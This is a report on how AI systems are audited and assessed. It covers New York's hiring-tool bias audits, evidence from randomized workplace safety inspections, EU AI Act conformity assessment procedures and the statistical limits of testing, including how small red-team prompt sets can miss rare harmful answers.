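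New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, gives the organisations it regulates even more discretion. Since July 2023, employers that use software to screen candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and race, but the law sets no minimum ratio. It also covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers can therefore use the same program and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

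For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched in late 2023 for these documents from 391 employers. They found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the city's employers. Even with a representative sample, an outsider could not calculate the rate of non-compliance without knowing which employers the law covers.

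In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail that threshold, and that some clients paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because a rejected applicant could use them in a discrimination suit. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but the published ratios are what one would expect if they were.

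An employer may use an audit that pools its data with those of other employers using the same software, and the published ratio can look good even if one of them has a large gap. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

Enforcement did little to make up for the weak rules. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations,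 but 75 per cent of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include asking companies to demonstrate their software where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. Stricter enforcement could get more employers to publish audits, but an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 would still satisfy this law by publishing the number.

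### Inspections that reduced injuries

The best evidence that checking can reduce harm comes from workplace safety. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces that were not chosen, pairing them by industry, region and size.

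Random selection matters because inspectors usually visit after an accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so a before-and-after comparison would wrongly credit the inspection for that drop. The researchers also counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that employers keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often order employers to keep better logs, which can make injuries appear to rise after a visit.

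Levine told a congressional subcommittee in June 2012 that inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs than the comparison group. The reduction lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or put companies out of business, although some estimates were imprecise. The effect on sales, for example, could have been anything from an 8.4 per cent fall to an 8.8 per cent rise.

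Levine described the study as a randomised trial, but the US Department of Labor classed it as non-experimental in a review and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names, so they had to construct a comparison group, which may include workplaces that were selected but never visited. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, so the result is credible, though less secure than that of a true experiment.

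The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did keep its lottery records. It covered 13,251 workplaces chosen for their high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being drawn in the lottery reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over about four years, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Only about 80 per cent of the workplaces drawn were inspected, so the effect of an inspection was about 4 per cent (3 ÷ 0.8). Even that is an underestimate, because inspectors also visited 24 per cent of the workplaces that had not been drawn, in some cases years later.

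In its published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and may treat the late inspections differently. Together, the California and federal results make it likely that inspections prevent injuries, but the size of the effect is less certain than the two figures of about 9 per cent suggest.

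A comparison of certified and uncertified companies would be much less informative. The federal safety agency also runs a voluntary programme whose members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages but, as Levine pointed out, membership requires a below-average injury rate. Suppose 100 average companies adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. After two years, some will have had fewer injuries than average by luck, and only they can join. The members will then look safer than their competitors and safer than they used to be. A certificate for AI systems that admits only good performers would likewise appear to improve safety even if it had no effect.

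### What separated the checks that worked

| Check | What the checker examined | Who chose the checker | What a bad result could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP's certification | Procedures and a design file, on announced visits | The manufacturer | Loss of the certificate |
| Gujarat, old system | Pollution, probably often without full measurements | The plant | Fines, closure or loss of electricity |
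| Gujarat, new system | Pollution, with a fifth of readings repeated | The researchers, at random | The same penalties |
| New York's hiring audits | Selection rates by sex and race | The employer | Nothing under this law, once published |
| California's inspections | The workplace | The state | Fines and orders to remove hazards |

In both successful cases, someone examined the hazard itself, the company could not choose the examiner, and a regulator could act on the result. The two Gujarat systems had the same penalties, so penalties were not enough while auditors were reporting false figures. Measurement was not enough in New York because an employer can publish an alarming ratio and keep using the tool. The DSA audits are backed by strong penalties, but platforms choose their auditors, who seldom test the algorithms.

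Only the comparison between the two Gujarat systems is experimental. PIP and the Californian workshops differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to announced visits alone. PIP and Nimrod are also famous because they ended badly, and an unknown number of similar certificates may have covered sound products. The explanations can also overlap, as they did when TÜV Rheinland examined procedures, had PIP as its client and worked under rules that did not require it to test an implant.

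### From factories to software

The Gujarat reform relied on measurements that a second person could repeat. Auditors and engineers sampled the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods, so a large and consistent gap between their results pointed to a false report. Some AI systems can be checked this way. For example, two assessors who run a triage model on the same patient records should get nearly the same error rate. An assessor can also keep a copy of the exact version tested, which makes software easier to recheck in this respect than a chimney, whose emissions vary from day to day. A platform that changes its recommendation algorithm every week would have to preserve old versions for the second assessor.

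Rechecking is much less useful when assessors disagree about what to measure. Two auditors can reach different conclusions about whether a platform has reduced its risks to elections without either of them lying or making a mistake. They can't be paid for accuracy because there is no agreed right answer.

The Californian inspectors also enforced rules that were evidently worth following. Levine reasons that enforcing the rules would not have reduced injuries if most of them had been costly and useless. No comparable evidence exists yet for the AI Act or New York's hiring law. Strictly enforcing a badly chosen requirement could produce accurate reports without reducing harm.

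Factory results could overstate or understate what a good inspection of software would achieve. A safety inspector sees the machine, the people who use it and the room they work in, while an assessor who examines a triage model at the company that built it may never see the nurse who needs four minutes to enter each patient's data. But the workplaces in the California study had 34 employees on average, and fixing one fault in a widely sold model could protect patients in hundreds of hospitals.

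Regulators of AI also lack the injury records that made the workplace studies possible. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal safety agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces more carefully, and nearly as many by simply going where it expected the most injuries. A credit regulator has no equivalent count of creditworthy people whom lenders refused. Regulators could still copy the lottery used in the workplace studies. New York's department, for example, cannot examine every employer, so it could draw names at random, test those employers' hiring software, and later compare their hiring with that of employers it did not draw. The comparison would require employers in both groups to report whom they rejected as well as whom they hired.

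## What does a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act check, and who does it?

A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements, which cover matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For credit scoring, hiring and most other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own system. Notified bodies will examine some biometric systems and much of the high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk rules are not yet compulsory. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

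### What the provider has to show

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 sets requirements for its provider. Each leaves some decisions to the provider.

| Article | What the provider must do | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the system | Test thresholds, and which remaining risks are acceptable |
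| 10: data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, with as few errors as possible, and look for biases | How much data on each group is sufficient |
| 11: technical documentation | Describe the design, data, tests and results before the system goes on sale | How to present the evidence |
| 12: records | Make the system log events automatically | Which events are relevant to its risks |
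| 13: information for deployers | Supply instructions covering the intended purpose, accuracy and known risks | Whether results for particular groups are appropriate to include |
| 14: human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits and override or stop it | Which safeguards suit the system |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an "appropriate" level throughout the system's life | The metric and the level |
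| 17: quality management system | Have written procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring and incidents | How elaborate they need to be for a company of its size |

The Act sets no minimum accuracy figure. It covers systems as different as exam graders and border-control tools, so no single figure would suit them all. An assessor can object that the minimum accuracy a provider has set is inappropriate, but the Act gives no number to compare it with.

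The hypothetical triage model, which performed well on average but poorly for infants, shows how much a conformity assessment depends on the assessor's judgement. If infants are as rare among the department's patients as they were in the test data, the data are representative and the provider has a good case that it meets Article 10. To object, the assessor would have to argue under Article 15 that the model's accuracy for infants is too low to be appropriate.

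The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns the requirements into questions for providers. Some are about whether the provider has, for example, a risk management system or technical documentation. A provider can truthfully answer yes to both without knowing how well its model works. The guide's question about data set quality is harder to answer from a checklist.

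Since the 2026 amendments, small and mid-sized companies may submit their documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The companies' systems must still meet the same requirements.

### Which systems need an assessment

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Annex I lists EU product laws. AI is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside assessment. Under the amendments, software that only adds convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

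A provider whose system is on the Annex III list can still conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's decision. The provider does not need prior approval, but it must document its reasoning, register the system in the EU's database and show the reasoning to any authority that asks for it. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. The European Commission has released draft guidelines on how to classify systems, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

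The amended text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and AI developed solely for scientific research. It still covers high-risk systems released under an open-source licence. In exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or public security, a national authority can let a provider sell a system for a limited time while the assessment is under way.

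The Act sets separate obligations for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and does not require a conformity assessment for them. A company that builds a hiring tool on one of these models must assess the tool, and may need information from the model's developer to do so. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the tool's builder needs.

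### A credit scorer and internal control

Suppose a company builds a model that scores loan applicants and sells it to banks. Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. Because a credit scorer profiles people, the company cannot claim that its system poses no significant risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, every listed use outside biometrics is assessed through internal control.

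*Annex VI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the procedure in less than a page. The company checks that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the model meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and checks that its design process and post-market monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the model. The company must keep the documentation for ten years, but no outsider reads it unless an authority asks for it.

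If a bank builds its own credit scorer and already follows the EU's rules on banks' internal governance, the Act treats most of Article 17 as fulfilled, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents.

Internal control could miss the problem in the earlier lending example, where the model passed the impact-ratio test but wrongly refused far more creditworthy applicants in group B than in group A. Article 10 requires the company to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, but it doesn't prescribe a measure. One company could in good faith choose the impact ratio, record a pass and complete the procedure. Another might follow up applicants whom banks had refused, discover the wrongful refusals and change the model before completing the same procedure.

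An outside assessor might have asked the first company why its data included no refused applicants. The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring and the other listed uses without new legislation from Parliament and the member states. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### What a notified body may demand

Among the Annex III uses, outside assessment is possible only for biometric systems, which identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications the Commission issues as a substitute, may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Outside assessment could therefore become rarer as more standards appear. If police, immigration or asylum authorities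 will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

*Annex VII* of the Act sets out the assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. The provider chooses the notified body and applies to have it examine the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. The provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and keep the most favourable answer.

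The notified body starts with the documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data it needs for its work, which the provider may give through a remote connection. It can also ask for more evidence or tell the provider to run further tests. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

A notified body can access the trained model, including its parameters, only as a last resort. It must need the access to judge compliance, must have exhausted all other reasonable means, and must give reasons for its request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply. These conditions concern looking inside the model, so the notified body can run test cases on the system and examine its answers much earlier. However, no set of tests can include every case the system will meet.

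These powers are considerable, but the notified body doesn't have to use most of them. It has to run its own tests only if it is dissatisfied with the provider's, so it may never run a system whose test report it finds convincing. Similarly, TÜV Rheinland had a duty to investigate PIP only if there was evidence of a problem.

The notified body issues a certificate if the system complies, and otherwise must refuse and explain why. A certificate for a biometric system can last up to four years. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

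The notified body then audits the provider periodically. It may enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may run more tests on the systems it has certified. Annex VII does not specify how often audits take place. It also does not require unannounced visits, unlike the medical device rules that followed the PIP scandal.

### A diagnostic device

A program that marks possible tumours on lung scans is assessed differently because it is a medical device. EU law classifies devices by risk, and software that informs a diagnosis generally falls into a class that requires assessment by a notified body. That requirement also makes the program high-risk under the AI Act. From August 2028, its maker will follow the medical device procedure with the AI requirements added, so one assessment can cover both laws.

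The procedure depends partly on the device's class. The maker can often choose whether the notified body assesses its quality management system and documentation, or examines a representative device and then checks production. Under the amended Article 43(3), the notified body must also assess the maker's quality management system for AI, and has the same powers over data, tests and the trained model as in a biometric assessment. The maker can add the AI procedures to its existing quality management system for medical devices.

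The triage model could be high-risk in both ways. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, and software that ranks patients by urgency is probably a medical device. The amendments require systems covered by both to follow the product's conformity assessment procedure, so a notified body would assess the triage model. If the model did not count as a medical device, its provider would assess it without a notified body, although a wrong ranking would be just as dangerous.

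Some more lenient product laws let makers of toys and certain boats avoid an outside assessor if they apply harmonised standards. When such a product contains a high-risk AI system, the maker keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for that system.

The AI Act's requirements apply to cars and aircraft only as far as the laws covering those products adopt them. The amendments moved machinery into this group, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act. The diagnostic program may therefore have to meet fewer AI requirements in 2028 than the Act now contains.

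### A content-moderation classifier

The Act applies its high-risk requirements to listed uses and products. Software that detects hate speech and removes posts is on neither list, so it normally needs no conformity assessment. Such software can still wrongly silence people and let threats through, and freedom of expression is one of the fundamental rights the Act is meant to protect.

The largest platforms must still assess and audit their risks under the Digital Services Act. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the European Union calls those duties "the first point of entry" for assessing AI embedded in such platforms. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act for these systems, can also investigate breaches. Regulators will therefore begin with a kind of audit that seldom tested an algorithm in its first two years. Classifiers on smaller platforms do not undergo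 these audits.

The classifier's status can change with its purpose. If an employer adapts it to judge workers' behaviour from their messages, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must assess it, because monitoring and evaluating workers is on the Annex III list. The original developer must supply documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

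### Changes and systems already on sale

A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under the definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke, this is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented do not count.

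The credit scorer can update itself every month from new repayments without a new assessment, as long as it stays within limits that the company documented at the start. If the company later adds applicants' shopping histories, and this affects how accurate or biased the model is, a new assessment is required. Under internal control, the company decides whether a change requires a new assessment and carries it out itself. In a biometric assessment under Annex VII, the provider must report relevant changes to the notified body, which decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or carry out a new assessment.

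The definition of a substantial modification works badly for mistakes. A coding error like Equifax's could well qualify as one in a high-risk system, since nobody planned it and it made the scores less accurate. But the company would have to notice the error before it knew it needed a new assessment, and by then it should fix the code instead.

A company that lawfully sells or puts into use at least one unit of a system before the rules begin to apply can keep supplying the same model without any assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

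A credit scorer first sold to banks in November 2027 might therefore never need an assessment, while an identical one first sold in January 2028 would need one immediately. The exemption spares companies from reassessing products that have worked well for years. It also gives them a reason to launch early and to put off a redesign, even one that would make the system safer. The amendments do not specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in its design. For credit models, this may matter more than any other detail of the exemption.

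### The gaps that accreditation experts found

Jacobs and colleagues wrote the most detailed critique of these procedures, comparing the assessment routes for every product law that the Act then relied on. Their employer accredits the organisations that would gain work from more outside assessment, but readers can check their main points against the law.

One objection to internal control is that it happens only once. Annex VII provides for continuing audits of the provider's quality management system, but Annex VI, which covers internal control, has no equivalent. The provider of a credit scorer must still monitor the system after sale, but no assessor returns to check that it does. Jacobs and colleagues argue that whether a company follows its own procedures becomes clear only over time, and that a system that keeps learning may come to differ from the one the company assessed.

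The criticism is sound, but requiring providers to repeat their own assessments would do little to address it. A company that overlooked the wrongful refusals in group B the first time would probably use the same measure again. Periodic visits by a notified body would help more, but the provider would still choose and pay the assessor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

Another objection concerned AI in regulated products. The original Act required notified bodies to examine the AI system's documentation, but it left the assessment of the provider's organisation to each product law, and some required none. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding that assessment and deleting the provisions on examining the documentation, obtaining the data and testing the system. Jacobs and colleagues feared that a notified body could then approve the organisation without assessing its AI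 where a product law relied on quality assurance alone.

The final text addresses that objection. The enacted Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system, keeps the powers to examine data, tests and models, and adds the continuing audits from Annex VII. The article by Jacobs and colleagues appeared on 17 July 2026, a week before the EU published the amendments, and discusses only the proposal.

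The amendments left open a gap for custom-made medical devices. EU law lets manufacturers make most of these without a notified body, even in high-risk device classes, with an exception for the riskiest implants. AI in a product counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if the product needs an outside assessment, so AI in these devices does not. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight, or undergo the assessment. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions that could cause a patient's death, and think legislators probably created the gap by accident.

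The gap probably affects few devices, but it is serious for the patients concerned. A custom-made device is made to a written prescription for a particular patient, so a hospital's standard diagnostic program does not qualify, even though it analyses each patient individually. More devices could be affected if doctors begin to prescribe software built for one person.

The same dependence on product law causes a wider problem, because legislators wrote most of these laws without AI in mind. They decided which products needed an outside assessor by considering hazards such as moving parts or toxic materials. If a manufacturer adds AI to a product that legislators considered fairly safe, the AI may make it more dangerous without making it high-risk under the Act. Medical device law partly avoids this because it has its own rules for classifying software, but most of the other product laws have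 no comparable rules.

### Standards and assessors in December 2026

The Act leaves "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data undefined partly because European standards bodies are supposed to work out the details. The Commission asked for those standards in 2023. By October 2026 it had cited only one, EN 18286, in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, that standard took legal effect on 14 October.

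EN 18286 covers quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC, the standards organisations that wrote it, say in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that it "changes everything" and gives companies a clearer way to demonstrate compliance, especially with Article 17. If a company with a credit scorer follows the standard, authorities will presume that its procedures for testing and monitoring comply, but not that the model is accurate or that its data represent the people who apply for loans.

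The standard also does not let biometric providers choose internal control, because that option depends on standards for the system itself. If nothing changed before December 2027 and the Commission issued no common specifications, all new high-risk biometric systems would need an outside assessment.

Other standards are being drafted. One on cybersecurity, listed as a draft in June 2026 in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, gives criteria for deciding whether a safeguard adequately protects an AI system from attack. Another draft, prEN 18285, covers assessment. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it lists the kinds of evidence an assessor should expect for each requirement. This could make notified bodies more consistent and might reduce the risk that one accepts a description of a test where another would ask for the results.

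How the standards bodies settle such details is in dispute. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The people who write a standard on accuracy or bias may in practice decide how many wrongful refusals a credit-scoring system can make and still pass.

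The supply of assessors is uncertain too. The EU said it postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not in place on time. To become a notified body under the Act, an organisation must show that it is competent for particular kinds of AI, using a new list of codes. To assess the tumour program, it would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for machine learning on images. Agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, comes under a code for emerging technologies.

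Notified bodies that already certify medical devices and other products can at first assess the AI in those products without a separate designation, if national authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble to the amendments describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for products begin to apply in August 2028. The article sets only a deadline for applying, and a preamble cannot override it, but device makers planning for August 2028 cannot yet be sure which notified bodies will be available.

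The Commission will be responsible for the outside assessment of some systems, including biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It must delegate the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf but are paid by the provider. The Commission can withdraw the delegation if they perform badly.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so there is no record of how mandatory assessments perform. Nobody knows how often providers will fail their own systems, how often notified bodies will run their own tests, or whether fewer people will be harmed. The exemption for older systems could help answer the last question, because unassessed credit-scoring systems will lawfully remain on sale alongside assessed ones. Researchers comparing wrongful refusals between the two groups would have to account for the systems' ages, since newer models may be better for reasons unrelated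 to the assessment.

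## What can an assessment establish about how a model will behave?

An assessor can establish how one version of a model performed on a given set of tests, and whether its provider kept the records the law requires. To conclude anything about later use, the assessor must assume that the tests resemble that use and that neither the model nor the people around it will change much. When failures are rare but serious, even thousands of successful tests may not rule out hundreds of injuries.

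### What an assessor can check directly

Compliance with some of the AI Act's duties can be checked with a simple comparison. For example, providers must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, so an assessor can compare that minimum with how long a company keeps them. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads companies' answers to compliance questionnaires and identifies technical gaps. The software made no mistakes about log retention, but the researchers found that most gaps in robustness and human oversight show up only when someone examines a running or tested system.

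An assessor can trace a sample of the training data back to its source and rerun a model on the provider's test set to confirm the reported accuracy. If the test records include age or sex, the same run gives error rates by group. The assessor can also try known attacks and try overriding a decision. For that last check, Driouich and colleagues separately test whether a person can disregard an output, override it and reverse it, each within the time available.

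Buscemi and colleagues show that much of an assessment could consist of paperwork. They divide the Act's duties into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and match these with 66 checks. They label 53 of the checks as controls, such as documents and procedures, and only 13 as tests. All seven checks on human oversight are controls. Some of the tests could also become document checks. For red teaming, the assessor examines whether anyone has attacked the system to find its weaknesses.

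The number of checks does not measure effort, since one accuracy test may take longer than ten document checks. The researchers do not present their list as complete. The list sets no pass marks, so a company could complete all 66 checks without learning whether its model is good enough.

They tried the mapping on software that the vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. Some entries record completed work, such as tests with simulated attacks. Others describe work still to be done, such as making sure the system has a simpler fallback. The entry on performance lists a detection rate as required evidence but does not give the figure, so a reader cannot tell how many attacks the software misses.

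Small companies may rely on free online tools to check their compliance with the EU AI Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. The tools covered the Act's risk categories more consistently than its rules on data, robustness and cybersecurity, and their advice often only restated the law. The researchers warn of "a false sense of compliance".

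### A trial self-certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took a system through a voluntary assessment from start to finish. The system is part of an art installation, where it recognises emotions in viewers' faces and the film they are watching changes in response. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and assessed two of the catalogue's six dimensions of trustworthiness: reliability and fairness.

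The researchers first rebuilt the installation's original model, which sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right 54 per cent of the time, a figure already in the existing documentation. Their tests also found that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that an even split across the four emotions would give. They concluded that the model was unreliable and that the accuracy figure had obscured this. The low confidence may be partly due to how they converted the model's outputs into percentages, because its training method did not reward confident answers.

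The original data also lacked labels for race, sex and age, so nobody could calculate error rates by group. The researchers added labels with software that estimates these characteristics from a face, so their fairness results depend partly on that software's estimates. They then built a larger model and trained it on more varied images, including some with simulated poor lighting or head coverings.

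The new model was right 68.19 per cent of the time, above the minimum of 60 per cent, and passed on both dimensions. Its accuracy differed by less than 4 percentage points between men and women and by less than 8 between racial groups, but it was only 45.61 per cent for people over 70. The researchers disclosed this gap but did not fix it, because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They said the gap would have to be fixed before the model was put to other uses.

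They also counted a rise in average confidence to 78.7 per cent as an improvement. A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies. If the figure covers all the test images, the new model is overconfident by about 10 points. Buscemi and colleagues list calibration among their 13 tests, so an assessor using their mapping might have questioned this result.

The trial is good evidence that an assessment can improve a system when the assessors are free to rebuild the model. It is weak evidence about how an outside assessor would judge the result, because the researchers graded their own work. The trial was also not a legal conformity assessment. Emotion recognition is a biometric use under the Act, so without harmonised standards for the system itself, a company selling it would need a notified body to assess the system.

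### What a run without failures establishes

Suppose the provider of the triage model tests it on 3,000 patients, and it never ranks a critically ill patient as able to wait. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

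When no test has failed, the rule of three divides three by the number of tests to give an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 tests without a dangerous ranking, the limit is 0.1 per cent. If hospitals use the model on 400,000 patients a year, that result is compatible with as many as 400 dangerous rankings a year. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, because the rule gives an upper limit and not an estimate.

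The bound is much looser for small groups. If 60 of the 3,000 patients were infants and the model failed on none of them, its failure rate for infants could still be nearly 5 per cent. Showing that the model fails less than once in a million patients would take about three million tests without a failure.

A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent. The provider cannot lower it again by correcting that error and rerunning the same tests, because it now knows which case to fix, so it needs to test on new patients.

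Zero observed events do not mean zero risk. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a seminal discussion of this point in 1983. Developers of AI models still often test with too few cases to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. One set, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts. A model that answers harmfully once in every 1,000 prompts has a 73 per cent chance of passing the whole set. A 95 per cent chance of catching such a model requires about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets has 2,100. For a model that fails once in 100 prompts, 299 are enough, and seven of the sets have at least that many.

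A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers can collect more answers by repeating each prompt. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), researchers collected 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts. They multiplied the failure rate by the expected number of uses to estimate how many failures would occur. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more on this estimate. It also depends on whether testers count only harmful answers as failures, or also count other answers that aren't refusals, or even gibberish.

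Repeating the 90 prompts shows how often a model fails on them, but gives less evidence about other prompts. If all 9,000 answers were harmless and counted as independent tests, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.03 per cent. If a model always fails on certain prompts and never on the rest, the 9,000 answers count as only 90 tests, and the bound is 3.3 per cent. Most models probably fall in between. An assessor therefore needs to know how many different situations a provider tested as well as how many answers it collected.

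### When use differs from the tests

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system, so its bound may not hold for a different mix of patients. Suppose the triage model gives dangerous rankings to 3 per cent of infants and to nobody else. It would have a 16 per cent chance of making no mistakes on the 60 infants in the test. In a hospital where 2 per cent of patients are infants, as in the test, its overall failure rate is 0.06 per cent, which is below the bound of 0.1 per cent. In a children's hospital where half the patients are infants, the rate is 1.5 per cent, or 15 times the bound.

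The emotion-recognition system has the same weakness. If four-fifths of its audience were over 70, its overall accuracy would fall to about 50 per cent, below its own 60 per cent minimum.

Providers can reduce this problem by publishing results for each group, along with the number of people tested. The children's hospital could then work out a bound for its own patients and would see that 60 infants were too few. This works only for differences that somebody has recorded. The model might fail on records from one brand of blood pressure monitor, and nobody would find out if the test data did not list the brand. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) examines this problem mathematically. It covers systems whose behaviour depends on a hidden context, when tests reveal only their inputs and outputs.

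More realistic testing helps predict how a model will behave. A provider could run the triage model in several hospitals without showing staff its rankings, then compare the rankings with patients' outcomes. Driouich and colleagues count laboratory-only testing as a compliance gap in itself. But such a trial, if run in winter, cannot include next summer's patients, or show how nurses will respond to the rankings, because they have not seen them.

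### Accurate enough, and fair by which measure?

An assessor can confirm that a model is 95 per cent accurate but must use judgement to decide whether that is "appropriate", because the Act sets no figure. The choice of measure matters as much as the level. If 10 of 1,000 emergency patients are critically ill, a model that ranks nobody as critical is 99 per cent accurate but misses all 10. For triage, an assessor would want to know what share of critical patients the model misses and how many other patients it wrongly ranks as critical.

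Driouich and colleagues also count it as a gap when a company says only that its model is "better than baseline". A fixed minimum lets an assessor fail a system that falls short of it, but the minimum itself may be wrong. The provider's reasons for choosing it may deserve more scrutiny than the test result.

Fairness is harder to assess, because a model can meet one reasonable measure of it only by failing another. This conflict can arise when a lender's model assesses two groups of applicants who would repay at different rates.

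| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 250 |
| Would repay and approved | 400 (80% of 500) | 200 (80% of 250) |
| Would not repay but approved | 100 (20% of 500) | 50 (7% of 750) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 25% |

In each group, the model approves 80 per cent of creditworthy people, and 80 per cent of approved applicants repay. But applicants who would not repay are three times as likely to get a loan if they belong to group A, and the impact ratio is 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.8.

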